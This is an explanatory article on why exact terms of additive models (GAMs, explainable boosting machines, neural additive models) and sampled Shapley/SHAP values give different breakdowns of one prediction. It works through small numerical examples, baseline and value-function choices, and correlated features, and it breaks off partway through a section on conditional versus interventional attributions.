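# Exact additive terms and sampled Shapley values: why two breakdowns of one prediction differ

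## Two ways to divide a prediction among its features

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs, or features. For example, a lender whose model gives an applicant a risk score of 3 may want to know how much of the 3 came from income and how much from existing debt. Two methods are common. If a model computes its output as a sum, the terms of that sum can serve as the shares. For any model, an analyst can also replace some of the features with stand-in values, record how the output changes, and average the changes into Shapley values, a concept from game theory. SHAP is the family of methods that explain predictions with exact or estimated Shapley values.

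The two procedures can give different shares for the same prediction. Take a model with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, which computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2.$$

At the input (1,1) the output is 3. The summands are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for the two features jointly. The Shapley values, measured against an input where both features are 0, are 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Both breakdowns add up to 3, and both were calculated exactly, without sampling, so the difference between them comes entirely from their definitions.

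### Shares read from the model's own sum

An additive model (GAM, for generalized additive model) is one whose output, before any final transformation, is a constant plus one function per feature:

$$s(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

A model term is a literal summand of this kind, evaluated at the input in question. The form comes from statistics. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) started from linear regression, where each feature has a single coefficient, and replaced each straight line with a smooth curve estimated from data. It kept the sum, which makes the model readable because each feature's term depends on that feature alone and enters the output by addition. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) gives this as the reason for treating the term's value as the feature's contribution.

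Even these terms depend on a convention. Adding 5 to $f_1$ everywhere and subtracting 5 from the constant changes no predictions, so the size of a term means little until its zero point is fixed. Hastie and Tibshirani fixed it by requiring each curve to average zero.

Many models relate the sum to their final output through a fixed function called the link function. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, Hastie and Tibshirani set the sum equal to the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$. The terms add up to the sum, but their converted values generally don't add up to the final output. If the 3 in the example were a log-odds score, the probability would be about 0.95. Converting the summands 2 and 1 separately would give about 0.88 and 0.73, which don't add up to 0.95.

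In a plain additive model, switching $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by the same amount whatever $x_2$ is. In the example, it adds 2 when $x_2$ is 0 and 3 when $x_2$ is 1, because $f$ includes the product $x_1x_2$. This product is an interaction term, meaning that it cannot be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. Strictly, then, $f$ is an additive model with one interaction term added. Models extended this way are in everyday use. For instance, the explainable boosting machine in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) computes a log-odds score from an intercept, one term per feature and terms for selected pairs of features.

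Once a model includes interaction terms, there is more than one way to write the same function as a sum, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. The example can also be written as $3x_1 - x_1(1-x_2)$, and in that version the terms at (1,1) are 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for the pair. A model term is exact in the sense that the model computes it, but it depends on how someone wrote the model down as well as on the function.

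### Shares averaged over orders of joining

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a solution for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and then have to divide it. A coalition is any set of players, and a value function $v$ gives the amount each coalition can secure on its own. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value by a thought experiment in which players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the average increase in $v$ when that player joins those already there.

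In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants own only their labour. With a single peasant, neither can grow corn alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole crop. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the crop.

To carry this over to a model, let the features be the players and the prediction the thing they earn. A coalition is now the set of features treated as present in one evaluation, and the value function is the rule that gives the model's output when only those features are present. There is an awkwardness in this that the cornfield does not have. A model normally wants a number in every slot, and there is no such thing as running it on $x_1$ alone. Something has to stand in for the absent features. The simplest choice is a baseline, a single reference input $x'$ that supplies the missing values, so that

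$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, those in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take the baseline's. An analyst may instead use a background, a set or distribution of reference inputs, and average the output over it.

With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average effect on the value function over all orders of joining:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

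The bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $n!$ feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ such orders, because the features before $i$ can come in any order and so can those after it.

For the example, take (0,0) as the baseline. Two features make four coalitions:

- $v(\emptyset) = f(0,0) = 0$
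- $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 2$
- $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 0$
- $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 3$

There are only two orders of joining, so each carries a weight of one half.

| Order | Change when $x_1$ joins | Change when $x_2$ joins |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever feature is added first, $x_1$ contributes 2 from its own term. The remaining 1 comes from the product $x_1x_2$, which contributes nothing until both features are present. As in the landlord and peasant example, the feature added second gets this 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 on average. The list of model terms has a separate line for the pair, but a list of Shapley values has only one line per feature, so the pair's 1 has to be split between them.

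### Four axioms, and what they make unique

The usual reason for averaging over orders, rather than doing something simpler, is that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. *TopoSHAP* (2026) gives them as formulas, and the names below follow *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026).

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Game theorists set $v(\emptyset)=0$, which makes the total $v(N)$. For a model, $v(\emptyset)$ is the prediction at the baseline $x'$, which is seldom zero, so the shares add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the form given in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). In the example $f(0,0)=0$, so they add up to $f(x)$ itself. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features $i$ and $j$ that are interchangeable, meaning that $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ containing neither. The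 dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. Linearity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two, and that scaling the value function scales the shares. Some authors count three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley worded efficiency so that it already covered features that contribute nothing.

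In the example, these conditions determine the answer without any reference to orders. The value function $v$ is the sum of a part that comes from $2x_1$ and a part that comes from $x_1x_2$. In the $2x_1$ part, $x_2$ is a dummy and gets 0, so by efficiency $x_1$ gets 2. In the $x_1x_2$ part, the features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 0.5. By linearity, the totals are 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves the general case the same way. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of some fixed set of players and 0 otherwise. The dummy, symmetry and efficiency axioms determine each player's share in each of those games, and linearity combines the shares using the same weights.

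Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of $v$ itself. This answers an objection to linearity, which can seem a strange requirement because a person explaining one prediction has no interest in sums of unrelated games. A subgame is what remains when some players may not contribute. In the example, barring $x_2$ leaves $2x_1$, and subtracting that from $v$ leaves the product. The derivation above used only games built this way.

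The Shapley value is the only valid rule only if all the conditions are required. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which counts three axioms, dropping any one of them allows a different rule that satisfies the others. Suppose an analyst always lets $x_1$ join first, so the shares are 2 and 1. This rule satisfies efficiency, dummy and linearity, but it breaks symmetry because it gives $x_2$ all of the 1 that the two features contribute jointly.

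*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP to machine learning, though three earlier methods it discusses had already applied Shapley values to predictions. The paper places six existing explanation methods in one class, those that approximate a prediction by a constant plus one number per feature, and argues that only Shapley values satisfy three properties within that class. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness gives nothing to a feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its share in the first model must be at least as large. The paper claims that these properties make symmetry redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproves this with a counterexample and proves that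 only Shapley values satisfy all the properties once symmetry is restored. The fixed-order rule shows why symmetry is needed, because it has the other three properties but treats interchangeable features unequally. Restoring symmetry corrects the argument for preferring Shapley values without changing any that have been computed.

The theorem gives one answer for a given value function, although people often cite it as if it gave one answer for a given model. In Shapley's economics, the value function is part of the problem, such as how much a field yields. With a model, the analyst has to build the value function, and Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes that the way of representing absent features is already fixed. If the baseline in the example changes to (0,1), the Shapley values become 3 and 0 for the same model and the same input.

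The breakdown also depends on the output scale. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining the same model in probabilities, log-odds or final decisions can change which feature matters most and even the sign of a feature's share. The effect is milder in the example. If $f$ is a log-odds score, the Shapley values of the probability against the zero baseline are about 0.417 and 0.036, a ratio of nearly twelve to one, compared with five to one on the log-odds scale.

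Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result meaningless, which seems too strong. Once the value function is fixed, the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing it, including the fixed-order rule. But they are right that the theorem doesn't help choose the value function, and that the axioms constrain $v$ and need not hold for $f$. In one of their cases, the value function depends on correlations in the data, and a feature the model never uses receives half the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude more moderately that every attribution relies on assumptions and that anyone who reports one should also report its assumptions.

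*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* accepts that linearity makes sense for additive models, but argues that for other models Shapley values are a poor guide to which change in the data would move the prediction most. In the example, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 1. These figures can't match either breakdown, because each includes the pair's 1 in full, which brings their sum to 4. The effect of changing one feature is better measured by changing it and recomputing the prediction.

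### Quantity, computation and precision

People who compare two breakdowns tend to confuse three questions: what quantity the numbers are supposed to be, how a program computes it, and how accurate the result is. The term "SHAP" adds to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by a conditional value function, which fills in absent features from their distribution given the present ones. They then proposed to approximate this function by assuming that features are independent, and to save time by evaluating only a sample of coalitions. Both steps are called approximations, but the independence assumption replaces the value function, and so changes the quantity, unless the features really are independent. Sampling only adds error to the estimate. Kernel SHAP, the popular algorithm from the same paper, approximates Shapley values for the interventional value function, as Bordt and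 von Luxburg note. This function fills in absent features from the background data without regard to the present ones. The label "SHAP values" on a chart is therefore not enough to identify which quantity the chart shows.

Four evaluations of $f$ were enough for two features, but twenty features have $2^{20}$ coalitions, a little over a million. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* treats estimation as unavoidable for medium to large numbers of features when the method can use only the model's outputs. A method that also uses the model's structure can avoid estimation. For example, Lundberg and Lee compute the Shapley values of linear models with independent features directly from the coefficients.

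"Exact" model terms and "sampled" Shapley values therefore differ in two ways. They are different quantities, and sampling adds error to the Shapley values. In the example, the Shapley value of 2.5 is as exact as the model term of 2. A program that estimated the Shapley value from ten random orders of joining might report 2.4 or 2.7, but with more orders its estimate would approach 2.5 rather than 2.

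## Reading the terms out of an additive model

To break a prediction into model terms, an analyst lists the model's constant (the intercept), the value of each feature's function at the given input, and the value of each interaction term separately, then adds them up. The total should equal the model's score, which is its output before any link function. If it doesn't, a term is missing from the list. The procedure is the same for every additive model, but models store their functions in different forms.

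In a linear model, a feature's term is its coefficient times its value, so a coefficient of 0.5 and a value of 40 give a term of 20. For a categorical feature such as region, the software usually picks one category as the reference level, gives it a term of zero, and fits a coefficient for each of the others that measures its difference from the reference.

A spline GAM gives each numerical feature a smooth curve, which is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. Fitting sets the weights. In mgcv, a package for the statistical language R, fitting also penalizes curves that bend too much and chooses the strength of the penalty automatically, according to CRAN's *Package {mgcv}*. You can compute a term by hand by evaluating the basis functions at the feature's value, multiplying each by its weight, and adding the results. RDocumentation has a code template for doing this outside R.

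The `type="terms"` option in mgcv returns every component of the score except the intercept and any offset, according to the R Project documentation. An offset is a known quantity added to the score without a fitted coefficient, such as the logarithm of an insurance policy's duration. The returned columns add up to the full score only after the intercept and any offset are added back, so the total is worth checking every time.

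A neural additive model (NAM) has a small neural network for each feature. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, write the model as a learned constant plus the outputs of these networks, so running one feature's network on its value gives that feature's term. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, instead builds a NAM as a single network and removes every connection that would mix features. Each feature then has its own group of units, and its term is the subtotal that group contributes to the output.

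Because of the way it learns, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) stores each function as a table, which makes its terms the easiest to read.

### How an EBM becomes a set of tables

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* describes the training for a yes-or-no outcome. The model starts as a constant, the log-odds of a "yes" in the training data. The algorithm then fits a shallow decision tree to the remaining errors, using only the first feature. It multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate, 0.01 in that paper, and adds the result to the model. It recalculates the errors and does the same with the second feature, continuing until it has used every feature. It repeats this cycle for up to 5,000 rounds.

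A decision tree on one feature cuts that feature's range into intervals and assigns a number to each. Adding up thousands of such trees gives another function of the same kind:

$$\bar f_i(x_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \eta\, h_i^t(x_i),$$

where $h_i^t$ is the tree for feature $i$ in round $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ is the number of rounds. Once training ends, the software no longer needs the trees. It can keep one number per interval and look it up.

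The algorithm adds interaction terms afterwards. It fits a quick two-feature tree to the remaining errors for every pair of features and keeps the pairs whose trees reduce those errors most. It then trains these pairs in the same cyclic way, producing a two-dimensional table for each. In InterpretML, the Python library that implements EBMs, the default number of pairs is 0.9 times the number of features, and the pair tables are coarser, with at most 64 intervals per feature against 1,024 for single features. The reference page for the regression version, *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, lists these settings.

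The small learning rate and strict rotation are meant to make the order of the features irrelevant and give correlated features similar chances to explain the errors. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* still describes training this way, but the defaults changed in version 0.5.1, released in February 2024. Since then, the library has mixed in greedy steps, which update the feature expected to bring the largest improvement, at a default ratio of ten greedy steps to each cyclic one. The reference page warns that this can change the learned functions, and says that setting `greedy_ratio` to 0 restores something close to the older behaviour. Two EBMs trained on the same data with different versions of the library can therefore have different terms.

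By default, the library trains more than a dozen copies of the model on different samples of the data and averages them. The average of several tables is also a table, so the terms can be read in the same way.

### One prediction, line by line

InterpretML's *EBM Internals* has an example small enough to check by hand. The training data have three rows: Peru and 7.0 with a target of 450, Fiji and 8.0 with a target of 550, and Peru and 9.0 with a target of 350. The fitted model has an intercept of 450 and two tables.

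| Feature | Value | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Fiji | 84.55 |
| Country | Peru | −42.28 |
| Number | below 7.5 | 42.28 |
| Number | 7.5 up to 8.5 | 15.45 |
| Number | 8.5 or more | −57.72 |

For Fiji with 8.0, the country table gives 84.55 and the number table gives 15.45. The score is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550, exactly the model's prediction. Each table also has an entry for missing values and one for values that were not in the training data. Both entries are 0 here, so a row from Vietnam would get a country term of 0.

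The library's `eval_terms` function does the lookups and returns all the terms for a row, including the interaction terms. Adding `intercept_` to their sum gives the score. In R, `predict` with `type="terms"` does the same (Greenwell, 2025, *Explainable Boosting Machines*). In a multiclass model, each table entry holds one number per class, as InterpretML's *EBM Internals* shows, so each class has its own breakdown.

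An example with an interaction term shows why the total needs checking. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* works through a hypothetical prediction with an intercept of 0, terms of −0.36 and 0.13 for two features, and a term of 0.25 for the pair. It gives the total as −0.02, which means a probability of 49.5% and a prediction of "no". But the terms add up to +0.02, so the probability should be 50.5% and the prediction "yes".

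### What "exact" guarantees

Reading the terms requires no sampling or estimation, so doing it twice on the same fitted model gives the same numbers. The analyst also doesn't have to choose stand-in values for absent features. Each term depends only on its own inputs, so changing an applicant's debt cannot change the income term, although it can change an interaction term that involves both.

The terms show exactly what the fitted model computes, but the model can be wrong about the world. The lateral-spread EBM predicts whether ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, which shallow groundwater makes more likely. Yet its term for groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep is negative, so it lowers the predicted risk. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and only 2 of them had spread. The paper attributes the negative term to the model's lack of other relevant features, such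 as soil type.

The terms are exact for one trained model, but another training run could give different terms. InterpretML fixes its random seed at 42 by default, so repeating a run with the same data, settings and software will normally reproduce the model. This can hide how much the terms depend on the seed.

### Where the constants go

Constants can move between a term and the intercept, so every model needs a rule for the zero point of its terms, and the rule differs between models. EBMs use centred terms, where a centred term is a model term minus its average over the background, which here is the training data. In the example, the country terms for the three training rows are −42.28, 84.55 and −42.28. These average zero, as do the number terms.

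A linear model with Peru as the reference level would divide the same prediction differently. Peru's term would be 0, Fiji's would be 126.83, and the intercept would fall to 407.72. The prediction for Fiji with 8.0 would still be 550. Both terms for Fiji are correct, but 84.55 is measured relative to the average training row and 126.83 relative to Peru.

| Model | Where to find the constant | Zero point of the terms |
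|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Intercept | A value of 0 for numbers and the reference level for categories, unless the analyst centres them |
| Spline GAM in mgcv | Intercept and any offset, both absent from the `type="terms"` output | Smooth terms are centred; linear and categorical terms are raw |
| EBM in InterpretML | `intercept_` | All terms are centred on the training data |
| NAM | Learned constant | Depends on the implementation |

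Raw terms are easy to centre by subtracting each term's average over the training rows and adding that average to the intercept. Côté and Côté (2026) got the same effect in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* by subtracting the mean from each numerical feature before fitting their linear models, so that the terms would be comparable with those of spline GAMs and EBMs. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that GAMI-Net, a neural model, centres its terms and keeps a separate constant. The general NAM form has a learned constant but no rule that makes the terms average zero, so it is safest to assume that a NAM's terms are raw until a check shows otherwise.

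It is better to read the intercept from the model than to calculate it from the data. InterpretML's *Group Importances* describes the intercept as the average target for regression and, for classification, as the base rate of the positive class on a log scale. But with centred terms, a classifier's intercept is the average score, which is generally not the log-odds of the base rate. If half the rows have a probability of 0.5 and half have 0.9, the average score corresponds to a probability of 0.75, while the average probability is 0.70. Since January 2025 the library has also refitted the intercept after the rest of the model, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*.

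### When correlated features share an effect

Centring fixes the zero point of each term, but it doesn't determine how correlated features share an effect. In the three-row example, the country is Fiji exactly when the number is 8.0, so the data cannot show which of the two raised the target to 550. The first line below is the model InterpretML fitted. The other two are alternatives with the same intercept of 450.

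| Version | Fiji | Peru | Below 7.5 | 7.5 up to 8.5 | 8.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 84.55 | −42.28 | 42.28 | 15.45 | −57.72 |
| Number only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Mostly country | 100 | −50 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

All three versions have centred terms and predict 450, 550 and 350 for the training rows, but the country's share of the Fiji prediction is 84.55, 0 or 100, depending on the version. Their predictions differ only for combinations that never occurred in training. For Fiji with 7.0, for example, they predict 576.83, 450 and 600.

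Statisticians call this problem concurvity. In the definition that Siems and colleagues use, concurvity is perfect when some functions of the features, not all zero, and a constant add up to zero on every row. In the example, one such set of functions assigns 2 to Fiji, −1 to Peru, and 1, −2 and 1 to the three ranges of the number. Adding any multiple of these functions to the model changes its terms but not its predictions for the training rows. Features in real data rarely match this perfectly, but when they come close, many divisions fit almost equally well, and small details of the data or the training determine which one the model learns.

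Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three of seven features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, plus noise. $X_5$ was the square of $X_3$ with a little noise added. A NAM with terms for the three correct features had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.528 on test data. A NAM with a term for $X_3$ instead of $X_5$ had an error of 0.539. These are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.01, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the correct model.

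The terms can also change when only the random starting weights differ. Siems and colleagues trained the same kind of NAM 60 times on the California Housing data, which records house prices by district. The average test error was about 0.58. They measured each feature's importance as the average absolute size of its centred term. Importance varied most between runs for strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, or total bedrooms and number of households. The terms for households and population largely cancelled out. The term for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, was nearly the same in every run.

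Their remedy was to penalize correlation between terms during training. This made the importances more consistent but raised the test error to about 0.64. It also tended to give the whole effect to one feature of a correlated pair, and which feature received it could differ from run to run, so the penalty does not establish which one deserves the credit. Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways, as they did in a test with two closely related features.

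By contrast, Di Cecco fitted additive models to California Housing by four quite different methods, among them a NAM and an ensemble of one-split trees, and found that the centred functions agreed closely wherever data were plentiful and separated mainly in the sparse tails. The features may explain part of the difference from the earlier 60-run study, since Di Cecco's data had average rooms and bedrooms where that study had district totals, which rise and fall together. Di Cecco also compared one curve per method, which is a weaker test than 60 runs of one method. For average rooms and average bedrooms, whose correlation is above 0.8, Di Cecco attributes the agreement as much to the methods' shared bias towards smooth functions as to the data.

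For anyone who maintains a model, the more practical question is what happens to the terms when new data arrive. Côté and Côté imitated such an update with three public car-insurance datasets. They trained each model on a sample from 70% of the policies, added a matching sample from the other 30%, and trained it again from scratch. On held-out policies they then measured how far the terms had moved, as the square root of the total mean squared change, and how far the predictions had moved, as an average percentage. The results for claim frequency in one dataset of about 100,000 policyholders were:

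| Model | Movement of terms (log scale) | Average movement of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.063 | 4.1% |
| Spline GAM | 4.17 | 5.3% |
| EBM | 0.143 | 10.6% |

On this scale, a change of 4.17 in one term would by itself multiply or divide the prediction by about 64, yet the spline GAM's predictions moved by only 5.3% on average. The contrast comes partly from the two measures, because squaring gives a few extreme policies much more weight than a plain average does. But changes in different terms can also offset one another. Côté and Côté use this to explain why, for individual policies in another of the datasets, a large change in the terms did not necessarily bring a large change in the prediction. Most of the spline GAM's instability there came from a single feature, vehicle age, at the old end of the range where data were scarce. The EBM had steadier terms than the spline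 GAM but less steady predictions, so one kind of stability can't be used to judge the other.

Some of the EBM's movement came from its interaction terms. Many of the pairs that contributed most appeared in only one of the two models, because the algorithm selected a different set the second time. Starting the new model from the old one's predictions, instead of from scratch, cut the movement of the EBM's terms by about half or more in eight of nine cases. In most cases this changed the model's error by less than 1%.

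A single breakdown doesn't show this uncertainty, but an analyst can estimate it. InterpretML stores the standard deviation of each table entry across the copies it averages. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive confidence intervals for an EBM's functions without the repeated retraining this usually requires, although their method needs a modified form of boosting that averages the trees instead of adding them. An analyst can also retrain the model with several seeds and compare the terms for the prediction being explained.

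When two features are strongly correlated, the sum of their terms is usually more reliable than either term alone. As Di Cecco points out, the data determine that sum well for the combinations of values that occur. In the three-row example, the country and the number together contribute 100 to the Fiji prediction in every version of the model.

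## Deciding what an absent feature is replaced by

Unlike a model term, a Shapley value depends on what the analyst puts in place of the absent features.

### Three value functions

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, list the three most popular value functions. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a random row $X$ from the background, they are

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

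$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;\, X_{N\setminus S})\big],$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The worked example uses the single-baseline function. The interventional function, also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", takes the missing values from each background row in turn and averages the model's outputs. The conditional function, also called "observational" or "on-manifold", averages the outputs only over cases that share the present features' values.

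If a lender wants to explain one applicant's score, each of these functions gives a different kind of explanation. Single-baseline shares explain why the score differs from one reference applicant's score. Interventional shares explain how the score moves away from the background average as the lender overwrites the program's inputs with this applicant's values. Conditional shares explain how the expected score changes as the lender learns those values one at a time. The last two can differ because learning that an applicant has a high income also changes how much debt the lender expects the applicant to have, whereas overwriting the income field leaves the debt field unchanged.

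The running example, $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ at (1,1), illustrates the difference numerically. Suppose 40% of the background rows are (0,0), 40% are (1,1), and (0,1) and (1,0) make up 10% each. Each feature is then 1 in half of the rows, but the two features match in 80% of all rows.

| Quantity | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no features present | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Value with only $x_1$ present | 2.5 | 2.8 |
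| Value with only $x_2$ present | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Value with both present | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When only $x_1$ is present, the interventional function averages over all rows, half of which have $x_2 = 1$, so its value is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The conditional function averages only over the rows where $x_1$ is 1, and 80% of those have $x_2 = 1$, so its value is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree in general only when the features are mutually independent.

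### How the reference changes the shares

People who agree on the kind of value function must still choose a reference. These are the exact Shapley values for the running example at (1,1) with each possible baseline.

| Baseline | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 1.375 | 0.375 | 1.75 |

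Moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) reverses the ranking. At (1,0), $x_1$ already has its input value, so adding it to a coalition changes nothing and its share is 0. Similarly, with an all-zero baseline, an applicant with no debt would get a debt share of 0, even if having no debt greatly improves the model's score.

The last row of the table gives the interventional Shapley values for a background in which every combination of features is equally likely. Interventional values are always the average of the single-baseline values over the background, which Sundararajan and Najmi call random-baseline Shapley. Using a background therefore replaces a single reference with a weighted mixture of references, and the result still depends on the weights someone chooses.

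It would be natural to blame all this on the interaction term, but a purely additive model has the same problem. Take $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (1,1), where the model terms are 3 and 2. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of feature $i$ is its coefficient times its distance from the background mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, report. If the background means are 0.9 and 0.1, the shares are

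$$3(1 - 0.9) = 0.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 2(1 - 0.1) = 1.8.$$

The feature $x_1$ has the larger term but the smaller share. Almost every row in this background has $x_1 = 1$, so that value does little to distinguish the input from the average. The value $x_2 = 1$ is rare, so it distinguishes the input more. The shares add up to only 2.1 because they leave out the background average of 2.9.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard a similar case as a defect. Their model is $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is either 1 or 2, and the input is (2,2). If $x_1$ is 2 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ is 2 with probability $q$, the shares are $1-p$ and $1-q$. The model treats the features identically and their values are equal, yet their shares differ unless $p = q$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the difference makes sense, because the value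 farther from its mean contributes more to the output's distance from its own mean. This reply is convincing as an account of why a prediction is unusual, but the model terms are the better source for how many points each feature added to the score.

An analyst can also limit the background to rows for which the model gave a particular output. For example, a background of approved applications can be used to explain why a rejected applicant's score differs from the scores of approved applicants. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared this and seven other ways of representing absent features on five datasets, including one of real financial transactions. They used the same type of estimator for all eight so that differences between algorithms would not obscure differences between definitions.

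No variant came first on every measure. The all-zero baseline did best on a test that removes features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model becomes uncertain. It scored 0.11 against 0.19 for a baseline of feature means (lower is better), but the uncertainties, 0.08 and 0.13, are too large for that gap to mean much. The all-zero baseline's feature rankings differed from those of the variants that draw on the data, so an analyst who switches from zeros to real background rows can expect a different ranking.

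Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested the explanations on 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight variants made the participants' decisions more accurate, although explanations made the participants more confident. Performance on the task therefore gives no reason to prefer one reference over another.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos, and derived correct explanations from the equations to use as references. Methods with a built-in baseline had separate references from methods like SHAP, where the user picks the baseline. The researchers found that the families of methods measure different things rather than approximate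 a single true explanation. They list the choice of baseline among the things that can distort the size or direction of a feature's reported effect.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The conditional value function has a property that the other two lack. Suppose a model computes $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ completely. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At the input (1,1), the conditional values are:

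- $v(\emptyset) = 0$, the average output
- $v(\{1\}) = 1$, because the output is $x_1$
- $v(\{2\}) = 0.8$, the expected value of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 1
- $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$

If $x_1$ joins first it adds 1, and if it joins second it adds only 0.2, because $x_2$ has already added 0.8 through its correlation with $x_1$. The share of $x_1$ is the average of the two, 0.6. The unused feature, $x_2$, adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its share is 0.4. With a correlation of $\rho$, the shares at this input are $1-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$, so the unused feature's share approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1. The interventional shares are 1 and 0 whatever the correlation.

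The same thing happens with distributions other than the normal. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove a version for models that predict the time until an event such as death. A feature with no direct effect has a main effect of zero in the interventional decomposition, but a non-zero one in the conditional decomposition if it depends on a feature that has a direct effect. Chen and colleagues showed this in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they listed it among the features to explain, the conditional breakdown gave it credit and the shares of the other features shrank. The conditional breakdown therefore depends on which unused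 features the analyst lists.

### Is that an error?

Janzing and colleagues argue that it is, and that the mistake lies in confusing observation with intervention. Their argument treats the model as a piece of machinery. Its inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find out what an input does, one should set it by hand and see what happens to the output. Setting $x_1$ by hand breaks its link with the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is

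$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;\, X_{N\setminus S})\big].$$

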